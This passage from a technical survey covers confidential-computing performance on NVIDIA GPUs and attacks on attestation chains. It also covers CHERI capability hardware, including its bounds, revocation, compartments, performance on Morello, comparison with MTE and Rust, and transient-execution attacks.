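With direct connection, the GPU in the third step of the example reads the tokens from the VM's private memory, and hardware at both ends of the link encrypts them in transit. The driver no longer has to encrypt each transfer in software or copy it to a staging buffer. If the network card also supports the standard, GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected boundary.

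Direct connection also lets a faulty or malicious GPU reach the guest's private memory, whereas staging buffers limit it to memory that the guest has shared. The CPU has to distinguish the approved device from all others, and BreakFAST has shown that a host could disable AMD's check on device access.

The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new method. NVIDIA describes Blackwell as its first GPU to support it, but support in the rest of the system has taken longer. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their B200 system, so their results all include the overhead of staging buffers.

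### CPUs against an H100

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who received funding and hardware from Intel, compared SGX, TDX and the H100 on Meta's Llama 2 language models. Their CPU tests used fifth-generation Xeons, which have built-in circuits for the matrix calculations that language models need. On one processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2 percent and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 percent, compared with running directly on the machine. An ordinary VM reduced it by 1.8 to 5.4 percent, which accounts for part of the TDX reduction.

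Results were much worse with two processors. TDX lost 12 to 24 percent of its performance, and the overhead of SGX rose as high as 230 percent. Encrypting the traffic between the processors contributed, but the larger problem for SGX was its software, which treated both processors' memory as one pool and so could put all of a program's data in the wrong processor's memory.

The GPU test used an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud to run the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

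The H100 was much faster than the CPUs but cost more to rent. The cost estimates for TDX use Google's prices for short-term spare capacity. With small batches, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX, but the two were about equal at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86 percent price advantage for TDX into a 10 percent disadvantage. CPU TEEs can therefore be a sensible choice for a small model with few users, but these prices are a poor guide to the cost of running today's much larger models.

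### Where Blackwell loses time

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, the firm behind the SEV-SNP primer. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test with protection on and off, keeping the disks and GPUs the same. Protection hardly affected the GPUs' calculations. The performance losses came from communication, first between the VM and the GPU, and then between GPUs.

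Every time the VM submits work to the GPU, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In a test of a model called Qwen3.5-9B, the serving software submitted work about 185 times to produce one token for each of eight requests:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so these submissions account for almost the whole difference. A CUDA graph reduces this overhead by recording a series of GPU operations and launching them with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, recording the whole step in a graph cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

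A second delay occurs when the serving software copies finished tokens to the CPU. Normally the GPU works on the next tokens during the copy, but in confidential mode the software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With unmodified SGLang, a popular serving program, the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput on one B200.

Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread so that the main program didn't have to wait. With this and other patches, the time per token fell from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection. In throughput tests on a model with 72 billion weights, losses were under 1 percent at most settings but reached 6.5 percent for one combination of long prompts and long answers. These results aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen3-8B.

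Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent, and software can't remove this overhead. Its effect depends on how often the GPUs communicate. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3 percent of its throughput on eight GPUs in repeated tests with answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens it lost 14 percent, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the time when the answer is short. Using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss to 1.5 percent and kept 94 percent of the eight-GPU throughput.

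Training slowed more because the GPUs communicate constantly. Asad and Grunseid put the usual slowdown at 10 to 13 percent, but one test with a more compact, 8-bit number format took 24 percent longer. Their figures exclude the time to start and attest a VM.

Yin and Wang (2026), from the confidential computing company Phala, measured larger losses. Serving language models on Blackwell with TDX reduced throughput by 13 to 27 percent, even though a standard matrix calculation ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. They also attribute the losses to the path between the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its table shows losses of up to 7.5 percent. NVIDIA used software fixes similar to Asad and Grunseid's, which may explain much of the gap between its results and Phala's.

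| Tested by | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | SGX, one Xeon | Llama 2 | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | TDX, one Xeon | Llama 2 | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually under 1% |
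| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% with long answers |
| Yin and Wang | RTX PRO 6000 and B300 | Various serving tests | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |

Keeping performance losses small also depends on keeping data on the GPU. A single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, which limits transfers to about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory takes at least 18 seconds. This hardly matters if it happens once at start-up, but a service that keeps moving data between the CPU and GPU would be delayed repeatedly. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with speculative decoding, in which a system drafts several tokens using little computation and then has the main model check them. Their serving system, which also keeps users' data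 apart, lost up to 7 percent of its throughput in ordinary use and 10.7 percent with speculative decoding, largely because of the extra communication.

### A report from someone else's GPU

A remote customer can't see which computer a GPU is plugged into. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode, but the customer relies on the software in the VM to request that report from its own GPU and to send data nowhere else. The CPU's attestation provides the evidence that the VM is running trustworthy software.

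Chuang and colleagues broke this chain without needing any flaw in the GPU. They attacked dstack, a tool from Phala for running applications inside TDX. They signed a false TDX report with the Intel attestation key they had extracted through the memory bus, then presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

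NVIDIA's online verification service can check the CPU's and GPU's evidence together, but this doesn't help if an attacker has signed the CPU's evidence with a genuine key. A direct connection wouldn't help either, because the customer would still rely on the CPU's report to know that the connection exists.

Attacks on a running VM are just as serious for the GPU, because the VM holds the session keys and handles the prompts and weights before they reach the GPU. For example, an attacker who uses Fabricked to switch on debugging can read them in the VM without attacking the GPU.

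## CHERI: pointers that software cannot forge

A TEE does not protect a program from its own bugs, so a memory error in a program that serves an AI model can still expose the weights. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) stops many memory errors from doing damage, but it does not protect against a hostile host.

### The trouble with ordinary pointers

On most processors, a pointer is just a memory address stored as an integer. The processor can't distinguish an address that came from the program's memory allocator from one that the program miscalculated or copied from a network packet. It only checks the page tables, which let any instruction in a program use any of the program's pages.

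C and C++ leave finer checks to the programmer. A spatial error is an access outside the intended object, such as writing a 65th byte to a 64-byte buffer. A temporal error is an access to memory the program has already freed. According to the draft CHERI specification from RISC-V International (2024), this weak protection causes most software security vulnerabilities. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues report in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) that Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of their security problems to memory errors.

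### Inside a capability

CHERI replaces the integer with a capability. On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer, plus a one-bit tag. For a 64-byte buffer at address 0x1000 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number), it would contain:

| Field | Purpose | Value for the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Where the pointer currently points | 0x1000 |
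| Bounds | The first byte it may access, and the byte just after the last | 0x1000 and 0x1040 |
| Permissions | What the program may do there | Read and write, but not execute |
| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed | 0 (not sealed) |
| Tag | Whether the capability is valid | 1 |

A program can't access memory through a sealed capability or change the capability's address or bounds. Sealing is mainly useful for passing capabilities between compartments.

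The first four fields share the 128 bits, but the hardware keeps the tag separately. Every aligned 16-byte block of memory has its own tag, and the tag has no address, so a program can't write a 1 there. The tags add 1 bit for every 128, or about 0.8 percent, so a server with 64 gigabytes of memory needs another 512 megabytes for them.

Software can create a valid capability only by deriving it from another valid one, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. The processor checks the tag, bounds and permissions on every access. If a program writes ordinary data over even one byte of a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag.

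All authority therefore comes from the root capabilities that the hardware provides at start-up, which typically cover all of memory. The kernel derives narrower capabilities for each program. Within the program, the allocator narrows them again for each block it hands out, and the compiler does the same for variables on the stack.

### A 64-byte buffer

The table below shows what happens when a program with the buffer's capability tries various accesses. An access to address A is within bounds if 0x1000 ≤ A < 0x1040.

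| The program tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Write one byte at 0x103F | Succeeds, because this is the buffer's last byte |
| Write one byte at 0x1040 | Exception, because this is one byte past the end |
| Read eight bytes starting at 0x103C | Exception, because the last four bytes are outside |
| Extend the bounds to 128 bytes | The new capability has no tag, so using it causes an exception |
| Use the plain number 0x2000 as a pointer | Exception, because a number has no tag |
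| Write the exact bits of a valid capability into memory as ordinary data, then use them as a pointer | Exception, because writing the data cleared the tag |

On an ordinary processor, the one-byte overflow in the second row could be enough for an attack. If the program had stored a pointer at 0x1040, the extra byte would change part of its address, making it point somewhere else. CHERI blocks the write. Even if another part of the program had a capability that covered both objects and overwrote the pointer by mistake, the pointer would lose its tag.

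The last row shows why an attacker gains nothing by learning what a valid capability looks like. CHERI doesn't rely on a secret value that someone could guess or leak. However, an exception normally ends the program, so an attacker who can trigger the bug may still be able to shut down a service.

### Compressed bounds

Early versions of CHERI stored both bounds in full, which made each capability 256 bits long. The current format fits into 128 bits because the bounds are usually close to the address and share its upper bits. The capability stores only the lower bits of each bound and an exponent that sets their scale, as in a floating-point number.

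Small objects get exact bounds, but larger ones must start and end on round addresses. In the usual 64-bit RISC-V format, bounds are exact for lengths below 4,096 bytes. For a longer region of L bytes, the exponent is

E = ⌊log₂ L⌋ − 12

and both bounds must be multiples of 2^(E + 3).

For a buffer of 1,000,000 bytes, log₂ L is about 19.9, so E is 7 and the bounds must be multiples of 1,024. The smallest region that fits the buffer is 1,000,448 bytes. The allocator has to start the buffer at a multiple of 1,024 and leave the extra 448 bytes empty. If it put another object there, an overflow could reach that object without an exception. For a buffer of one gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes), the bounds must be multiples of two megabytes.

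The draft specification has one instruction that clears the tag if the requested bounds don't fit exactly, and another that rounds them up, though never beyond the bounds of the original capability.

Compression also limits how far a pointer can move outside its object. C programs sometimes move a pointer past the end of an array and bring it back before using it. CHERI allows this unless the pointer moves so far that the processor would decode its bounds differently, in which case the pointer loses its tag.

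### Finding pointers to freed memory

Suppose the program frees the 64-byte buffer but keeps a copy of its capability. The allocator then gives the same 64 bytes to another part of the program, which stores a password there. The old capability still has a valid tag and its bounds still cover those bytes, so anyone who can make the program use it can read the password.

CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, finds and cancels old capabilities to freed memory before the allocator reuses it. It can find them by checking tags, which distinguish capabilities from other data. On an ordinary machine, a program that scans memory can't reliably tell a pointer from an integer with the same value.

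CheriBSD's current method, Cornucopia Reloaded, works as follows:

1. When the program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it.
2. Once enough memory is in quarantine, the kernel pauses the program briefly, checks its registers for old capabilities and turns on a load barrier for its pages.
3. The program resumes. In the background, the kernel sweeps the pages that may contain capabilities and clears the tag of each one that points into the quarantine.
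4. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the kernel hasn't swept yet, the barrier stops it until the kernel has swept that page.
5. When the sweep is complete, the allocator can reuse the quarantined memory.

The previous version, Cornucopia, had no load barrier. The program could keep copying old capabilities to pages that the kernel had already swept, so the kernel had to stop the program and check those pages again. In tests on Arm's Morello prototype, Reloaded almost eliminated these pauses without using more processor time. It added 87 percent as much memory traffic as Cornucopia did in the median benchmark. The CHERI Alliance's *X730*, a certification record for a Codasip processor core, lists hardware support for the same scheme.

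An old capability keeps working until the sweep reaches it, but the risk is limited because the freed block contains only its old data until the sweep is over. A bigger gap is that this protection works only if the allocator knows the memory has been freed. Some databases request one large region and divide it up themselves. Unless their programmers adapt that code, CHERI treats the whole region as a single object that is still in use.

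### How many bugs it stops

In 2020, Microsoft's security researchers assessed the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of them. The study was done on paper; nobody had moved Windows to CHERI, and no attacker had tried to work around the protection.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues have since tested CHERI on real hardware, writing small programs with common memory bugs and running each one 200 times on Morello. CHERI caught every buffer overflow, out-of-bounds access and double free (freeing the same block twice). It did not catch uses of freed memory, because Morello's version of Linux lacks the revocation that CheriBSD has.

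CHERI also missed reads of uninitialised memory, where a program reads a new block before writing to it and finds data left from the block's previous use. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) points out that CHERI doesn't prevent these reads or enforce types. Without type enforcement, a program can misread one kind of record as another, as long as it stays within bounds. Compilers and allocators can deal with uninitialised memory by filling it with zeros before the program uses it.

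CHERI also fails to stop some overflows within an object. Suppose a user record contains a name followed by a setting that marks administrators. By default, CHERI compilers let a pointer to the name reach the whole record, because some existing programs rely on this. A name that is too long can therefore overwrite the setting. Developers can turn on narrower bounds, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured no slowdown from doing so in their small tests.

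The hardware can only enforce the bounds that software requests. Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023) tested several memory allocators on CheriBSD in *Picking a CHERI Allocator*. CheriBSD's default allocator and all but one of the others were vulnerable to at least some attacks.

### What Morello's numbers show

Most performance figures for CHERI come from Morello, a processor that Arm developed with the University of Cambridge and SRI International under a UK government programme and delivered in 2021. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes it as full-featured and server-class, but Arm built it for research and made only a limited number.

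Meignan--Masson and colleagues tried to move six databases to Morello. They also ran the databases on a commercial server with Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a simpler protection discussed below. Each figure compares a database with its unprotected version on the same machine.

| Database | Overhead with CHERI | Overhead with MTE | Lines added for CHERI | Lines added for MTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
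| Redis | 5% | 1% | 140 | 61 |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 53% | 7% | 12 | 13 |
| SQLite | None measurable | None measurable | 35 | 15 |
| LadyBugDB | Negligible | 9–14% | 55 | 63 |
| MySQL | Not ported | At most 6% | – | 56 |
| DuckDB | Only simple queries worked | Within 5% on average | – | 225 |

The researchers summarise CHERI's overhead as 20 to 60 percent, but of the four databases they could measure in full, only LevelDB falls in that range. LevelDB keeps recent data in a structure made mostly of pointers. Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, so half as many fit in the cache. Memory use rose by up to 66 percent for Redis and LevelDB but hardly changed for SQLite and LadyBugDB, which organise their data mostly with integers.

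Tests of single data structures showed much higher overheads, because the tests do little except follow and update pointers. Inserting data into one type of search tree took three times as long. The worst case, a queue shared between threads, had an overhead of 858 percent, which fell to 149 percent in a more realistic test with more threads. Real databases also spend time on work such as interpreting queries and writing logs, where CHERI adds little overhead.

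It isn't clear how much of this overhead comes from CHERI itself. In 2023, Bramley and colleagues doubted that comparing capability code with ordinary code on Morello was meaningful, because the compilers were immature and the hardware was a prototype. For example, Morello's branch predictor doesn't predict changes in the bounds on executable code, so the processor often stalls when one library calls another. A commercial chip could fix this, but larger pointers would still take up more of the cache.

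CHERI also needs extra chip area for wider registers, bounds checks and tags. The relative increase is largest on very small processors. In CHERIoT, a design for microcontrollers, adding capabilities roughly doubled the size of a minimal core, but so did adding a conventional memory-protection unit with 16 regions. The same additions should be a much smaller fraction of a server core, which consists mostly of caches, predictors and other hardware that CHERI does not change.

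### Moving software to CHERI

Porting Redis to CHERI added only 140 lines to about 281,000 lines of C and C++, or 0.05 percent. Most of the changes dealt with code that stored a pointer in a 64-bit integer and later converted it back, which discards the pointer's bounds and tag. C's `uintptr_t`, an integer type meant for holding pointers, preserves both on CHERI.

Other changes involved code that works only on ordinary processors. Redis treated its command-line arguments as one continuous buffer because they normally sit next to each other in memory. On CHERI each argument has its own bounds, so the researchers had to limit the buffer to the first argument.

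But a program can't use full CHERI protection until every library it depends on has been recompiled too. The team gave up on MySQL because they had no capability version of OpenSSL, the cryptographic library. They also could not get C++ exceptions, a standard way of handling errors, to work. And they found that the LLVM compiler could treat a valid capability and an invalid one as interchangeable if both held the same address, so a correct program might crash.

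A hybrid mode makes the change more gradual. Programmers mark selected pointers as capabilities and leave the rest as integers, but the unmarked pointers don't get bounds of their own.

The Morello team's results partly reflect the state of Linux on CHERI, which is newer than CheriBSD. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge serves its website from a Morello machine running CheriBSD and a capability version of the NGINX web server. Its programming guide draws on experience porting millions of lines of code. The CHERI Alliance, the industry group that promotes CHERI, reports in *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that operating systems and compilers are advancing faster than the hardware.

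### No server chips yet

The most important effort to standardise CHERI is for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use to design processors. RISC-V International plans to add CHERI as a new base instruction set, provisionally named Y. Simon Moore, who leads hardware research at the Cambridge centre, argues in *CHERI is being standardised* (2026) that the central ideas are understood well enough to standardise, including compressed capabilities and protection against both spatial and temporal errors.

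The standard is not finished. In October 2025, RISC-V International's architecture committee was still discussing the names and structure of the extensions, according to its *RISC-V Tech Journal*. In May 2026, LLVM accepted its first code for the new instructions, based on draft 0.9.8.2 (*[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)*). A ServeTheHome article on RISC-V's base instruction sets lists CHERI among those still in development.

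CHERI may take longer to reach cloud servers because the draft specification classes its hypervisor support as experimental. This means the hypervisor support isn't ready for approval, even if the main instruction set is.

Codasip's X730 is the first CHERI processor for RISC-V that other companies can license. It can run a full operating system such as Linux, but it executes instructions in program order, whereas server processors reorder them to save time. The CHERI Alliance certified the design in March 2026 against draft 0.9.3, which is older than the one LLVM used. Codasip says it spent more than 40 person-years verifying the design. The flaws it found and fixed included a bounds check that happened in the wrong order during speculative execution, so capability processors need protection from transient attacks too.

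Codasip has committed its business to CHERI. It sold its low-end processor business to the chip maker Onsemi for a reported $14.5 million (Jon Peddie Research, *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million*, 2026) and no longer focuses on licensing processors without CHERI. In CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*, chief executive Ron Black says the company now works mostly on mid-range and faster, out-of-order designs, and expects defence to be the first commercial market. Its competitor SCI Semiconductor makes microcontrollers and raised £5 million in September 2026. Both sums are small for the chip industry and far below the cost of designing a competitive server processor.

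Nobody appears to sell a server-class CHERI chip. *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) ranks the lack of silicon, including chips that can run Linux, first among the obstacles that organisations report. The CHERI Alliance's assessment describes most adoption as evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, and mentions weak commercial demand. Chip makers have little reason to build a CHERI server processor before customers ask for one, but customers can't properly test their software without one.

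### Rust and memory tagging

The programming language Rust prevents most memory errors without special hardware. Its compiler rejects code that might use freed memory, and the compiled program checks array bounds as it runs. Developers therefore learn about many bugs before release, while CHERI catches them only when they occur, usually by stopping the program.

The drawback is that someone has to write the program in Rust. MySQL alone has about four million lines of C and C++, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues say that rewriting mature databases of that size is often too expensive. Projects can still write new code in safer languages and leave most of the old code in place. Google largely credits this approach for reducing memory errors from 76 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

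Rust programs can contain sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its checks, and they often call libraries written in C. CHERI can check both, so it works well with Rust. Codasip already supplies a Rust compiler for the X730.

MTE is CHERI's closer rival because it also protects existing C and C++ programs. It gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 possible tags and stores a matching tag in the unused upper bits of the pointer. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. When the program frees a block, the allocator changes the block's tag so that old pointers no longer match.

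MTE keeps pointers the same size, so programs need few changes outside their allocators and can keep using existing libraries. But with only 16 tags, two blocks of memory sometimes get the same tag by chance. In Meignan--Masson and colleagues' tests, MTE caught 89 percent of out-of-bounds accesses and 88 percent of uses of freed memory.

| | CHERI | MTE | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | Always stopped, if software sets tight bounds | Stopped 89% of the time in tests | Prevented, except in unsafe code |
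| Use of freed memory | Stopped before the allocator reuses the memory, with revocation | Stopped 88% of the time in tests | Prevented, except in unsafe code |
| Work for an existing C program | Recompile everything and change some code | Mostly changes to the allocator | Rewrite it |
| Server hardware on sale | No | Yes | Any server |

MTE is good at finding bugs, because if a thousand servers run the same faulty program, some will soon report the error. It is less reliable against a determined attacker. If a service restarts after each crash and picks new tags, an attack that gets through 11 percent of the time will succeed after about nine attempts on average. An attacker who can read the tags through a side channel may not have to guess. The CHERI specification explicitly rejects this kind of protection because attackers can leak short random numbers or find them by trial and error.

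Critics of CHERI can fairly reply that MTE is the better option because, unlike CHERI, it is already on sale. It works on commercial servers and slows most databases by less than 10 percent, and a similar feature called ChkTag is planned for x86 processors. For a company running C++ services today, the practical choice is MTE for the old code and Rust for the new. But because MTE has only sixteen tags, which attackers can guess, CHERI has the stronger case where attackers can try repeatedly and nobody is going to rewrite the code, or where a developer wants to keep parts of one program apart even after an attacker has taken over one of them.

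## Compartments, and combining capabilities with enclaves

Bounds on pointers alone don't isolate one part of a program from another. In an ordinary call, a library starts with whatever capabilities the caller left in the registers and on the stack, and it can use those to load others from memory. To isolate the library, the program needs a way to call it that passes only the capabilities the library needs.

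### Sealed capabilities and call gates

A sealed capability cannot be used to access memory until code with an unsealing capability for its object type unseals it. A compartment that manages encrypted connections can therefore give each caller a sealed capability to its connection's state. The caller returns the capability with every message and the compartment unseals it, so the caller never gets access to the keys in that state.

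Sealing also makes call gates possible. A call gate is a fixed entrance to code that has different rights from its caller. The simplest kind is a sealed entry capability, or "sentry", which points to a function. Jumping to a sentry unseals it, but the caller can't read the function's code or jump into the middle of it. Larger CHERI processors also have a CInvoke instruction, which takes one sealed capability for code and another for data. It unseals both as it jumps, so the called code gains access to its own data as it starts to run.

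### Calling an untrusted library

CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, is an open-source platform for microcontrollers, the small chips in appliances and sensors. It has no page tables and relies on capabilities for all its isolation. When developers build the firmware, they divide it into compartments, each with its own code and global variables. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating system that connects these compartments.

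Suppose a device downloads a compressed file and unpacks it with a library that its developer doesn't trust. The developer puts the library in a compartment of its own. (CHERIoT also has ordinary shared libraries, but these run with all the caller's rights.) A call then works as follows:

1. The application prepares a read-only capability that covers only the compressed data, and a writable one that covers only the output buffer. It removes a permission called "global" from both, which prevents the library from keeping them after the call.
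2. The application passes these to the switcher, a trusted routine of about 355 instructions, with a sealed capability for the library's entry point. Only the switcher can unseal it.
3. The switcher records the return address on a separate stack that no compartment can access. It clears every register that doesn't hold an argument, limits the stack capability to the unused part of the stack, and erases that part.
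4. The switcher jumps to the library, which unpacks the data.
5. When the library returns, the switcher erases the library's part of the stack, clears all registers except those that hold the result, and restores the application's capabilities.

During the call, the library can access its own code and data, the two buffers, its part of the stack, and anything reachable from them.

| The library tries to | Result |
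|---|---|
| Change the compressed data | Exception, because the capability is read-only |
| Read the application's other variables | Fails, because it has no capability for them |
| Save a pointer to the output buffer for later | It can store a valid copy only on the stack, which the switcher erases |
| Send data over the network | Fails, unless the developer gave it access to the network compartment |
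| Return false output | Succeeds, so the application has to check the result |

If a bug makes the library try to write past the end of the output buffer, the hardware raises an exception before the write happens. The switcher then runs the library's error handler, which has only the library's rights. The handler can correct the problem, abandon the call or reset the compartment. If the library has no handler, the switcher abandons the call and returns control to the application.

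Amar and colleagues tested a reset by crashing the network software on a running device. The compartment restarted in 0.27 seconds, but the device needed another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server. An attacker who can trigger such a crash repeatedly could still keep the compartment restarting.

### Freed memory and firmware audits

CHERIoT stops old capabilities from working as soon as the program frees the memory, whereas CheriBSD waits for a sweep. The hardware keeps one revocation bit for every 8 bytes of the heap (the memory that programs allocate as they run), and the allocator sets the bits for a freed object. Whenever the processor loads a capability from memory, it checks the bit for the start of the object and clears the capability's tag if the bit is set.

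The allocator still needs a sweep before it can reuse the memory, but a separate hardware unit does the sweep in the background. Sweeping a megabyte takes about 1.5 milliseconds at 250 megahertz. Such a simple sweep would take much longer on a server, which has far more memory.

Before shipping a device, a company can also use CHERIoT to check what each part of the firmware may do. When the device starts, a compartment's import table holds its only capabilities to anything outside itself. The build tools list the contents of every import table in a report. An auditor can write rules, such as "only one compartment may call the network software", and have a program check the report against them, without needing the source code of every compartment.

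Amar and colleagues apply this to the 2024 backdoor in liblzma, a compression library. The attacker had gained control of the project and used the library to replace a cryptographic function that OpenSSH relied on. In a CHERIoT compartment, the library would have had no access to the cryptographic code, and a new request for network access would have shown up in the report. But an audit can't detect misuse of access that a compartment legitimately has, so a backdoor in the network software could pass every rule.

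### What compartments cost

An empty call to another compartment took 209 processor cycles in Amar and colleagues' tests, compared with 6 for an ordinary function call. Erasing the stack takes extra time, so a call that used 256 bytes of stack took 452 cycles, about as long as a simple system call on a conventional computer. Each extra compartment needed 83 bytes of memory. A complete test application, with 13 compartments, encrypted networking and a JavaScript interpreter, fitted in 243 kilobytes.

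The processor itself was about 21 percent slower on a standard benchmark than a similar core without CHERI. Amar and colleagues attribute much of this to the check for freed memory and to a narrow memory bus, which they chose to save chip area.

Existing code needed few changes. A network stack of about 25,000 lines ran with its source unmodified, but it needed a 1,700-line wrapper to safely serve callers that don't trust each other and to restart after a crash.

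CHERIoT's designers made these measurements at 33 megahertz on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new processor. Three of the paper's 13 authors work for SCI Semiconductor, which sells CHERIoT chips. One of the company's founders wrote CHERIoT's announcement of the first such chip, *ICENI on a development board* (2026), and discloses the interest there. ICENI arrived in March 2026 and runs at up to 250 megahertz. CHERIoT (2025) said in November 2025 that SCI would scale up to mass production in 2026.

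CHERIoT-Ibex, the core design that ICENI uses, may leak data through timing. Mueller (2026), in *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL*, reports that when code jumps to an address outside its bounds, the core raises an exception after a delay that depends on two bits of the data at that address. An attacker who could measure the delay might learn those bits. Amar and colleagues assume that the hardware has no side channels, so their security claims don't cover such a leak.

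### Compartments on larger systems

CheriBSD brings compartments to computers that have page tables and run many programs. It can put each of a program's shared libraries in its own compartment. The run-time linker, which connects a program to its libraries when the program starts, sets up the compartments and routes calls between them. Splitting a program this way usually adds less overhead than dividing it into separate processes, because the compartments can share an address space and pass each other capabilities directly.

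CheriBSD's compartments are less complete than CHERIoT's. According to Amar and colleagues, CheriBSD's compartments cover only applications, not the kernel, and the system has no built-in recovery from a compartment's faults and no support for audits. A compartment can also get more access than its developer intended. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) found that an attacker can follow capabilities left on the stack and heap to reach other capabilities. CHERIoT's switcher erases the stack on every call between compartments, partly to prevent this, but erasing takes time, and a large program may make such calls constantly.

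### Why the host stays in control

CHERI's protection depends on the software that holds the root capabilities. On CHERIoT this is the loader, which gives each compartment its first capabilities and then erases itself. On a server, the boot firmware would hold them first, then the hypervisor and the kernel. A malicious host could keep a capability to a customer's memory or load altered software. CHERI has no remote attestation, so the customer would have no proof of what the host loaded.

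CHERI doesn't encrypt memory either, so an interposer like the one used in TEE.fail could read data on the bus without building a dictionary of ciphertexts. Tampering is also a danger, because CHERI's checks can fail if the bits they rely on are changed. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a researcher flipped bits in an emulated CHERI processor. A single fault that widened a capability's bounds let an attacker change a program's data. Sentries were harder to attack, because the attacker needed either a valid capability or a second fault to restore a cleared tag. The experiments show what such faults would do, but not how easily someone could cause them in a real chip.

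### Forging a capability for an instant

CHERI's rules must also hold for instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and later discards. In *Safe Speculation for CHERI*, Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues (2024) found that the rules did not hold for such instructions on CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that reorders instructions. Their attack, Meltdown-CF, wrote the bits of a capability into memory as ordinary data, then executed an instruction to turn them into a valid capability without the necessary authority. The processor set the tag and passed the forged capability to the next instruction one cycle before it finished checking for that authority. That next instruction read another compartment's secret and left a trace of it in the cache.

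The attack read about 1.4 bytes per second without errors. The team expects it to be much faster on a commercial processor, since the FPGA version is slow.

To prevent such attacks, Fuchs and colleagues proposed the Capability Speculation Contract. Under this rule, even when a processor runs ahead, it may access memory only through capabilities that the program really holds or can reach through those. Making CHERI-Toooba follow the rule slowed it by 3.43 percent on average. Under the draft RISC-V standard, an illegal change to a capability now clears its tag instead of raising an exception, which encourages chip designers to finish the check before passing on the result.

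Arm had already chosen to clear tags on Morello, for unrelated reasons. *Transient-execution attacks on the CHERI Morello platform*, by Henes, Muench and colleagues, reports that tight bounds stopped one form of Spectre there, and that attempts to widen a capability's bounds transiently failed. Another form of Spectre, which misleads the processor about where a jump will go, still worked. The researchers think Morello's branch predictor stores whole capabilities, so a wrong prediction also supplies the wrong access rights. They describe their results as preliminary.

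The contract leaves another gap, because a program can still leak a secret it is allowed to read. For example, a wrongly predicted return could send the processor to code that uses a secret on the program's stack as an address. Every access would be within bounds, but the address would leave a trace in the cache. Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SCHERI*, carried out two attacks of this kind on an earlier CHERI design that tracks secret data. Their design treats data on the stack as secret unless the processor has marked it as public. Using a mathematical model of the processor, they proved that constant-time programs stay safe when the processor executes instructions speculatively. The proof doesn't cover power measurements or deliberately caused faults.

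### Enclaves made from capabilities

A capability architecture could protect a program from a hostile kernel if a smaller, trusted part of the machine held the root capabilities instead of the kernel. Esswood's *CheriOS* takes this approach with an operating system in which each compartment is designed on the assumption that the others, and the operating system itself, are malicious. A minimal hypervisor enforces the separation. Other designs also add enclaves.

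Systems that build enclaves on CHERI have to make sure that nothing else can reach an enclave's memory. Software can copy a capability freely, and CHERI keeps no record of the copies, so a kernel that hands over memory for an enclave might have kept a capability to it somewhere.

CHERI-TrEE (Van Strydonck, Noorman and colleagues, 2023) searches memory for such copies before it creates an enclave, which takes longer as memory grows. It also works directly with physical addresses, so it doesn't suit a computer whose operating system uses page tables. *Cerisier* (2026) formalises the design and provides a method for machine-checked proofs about attested code.

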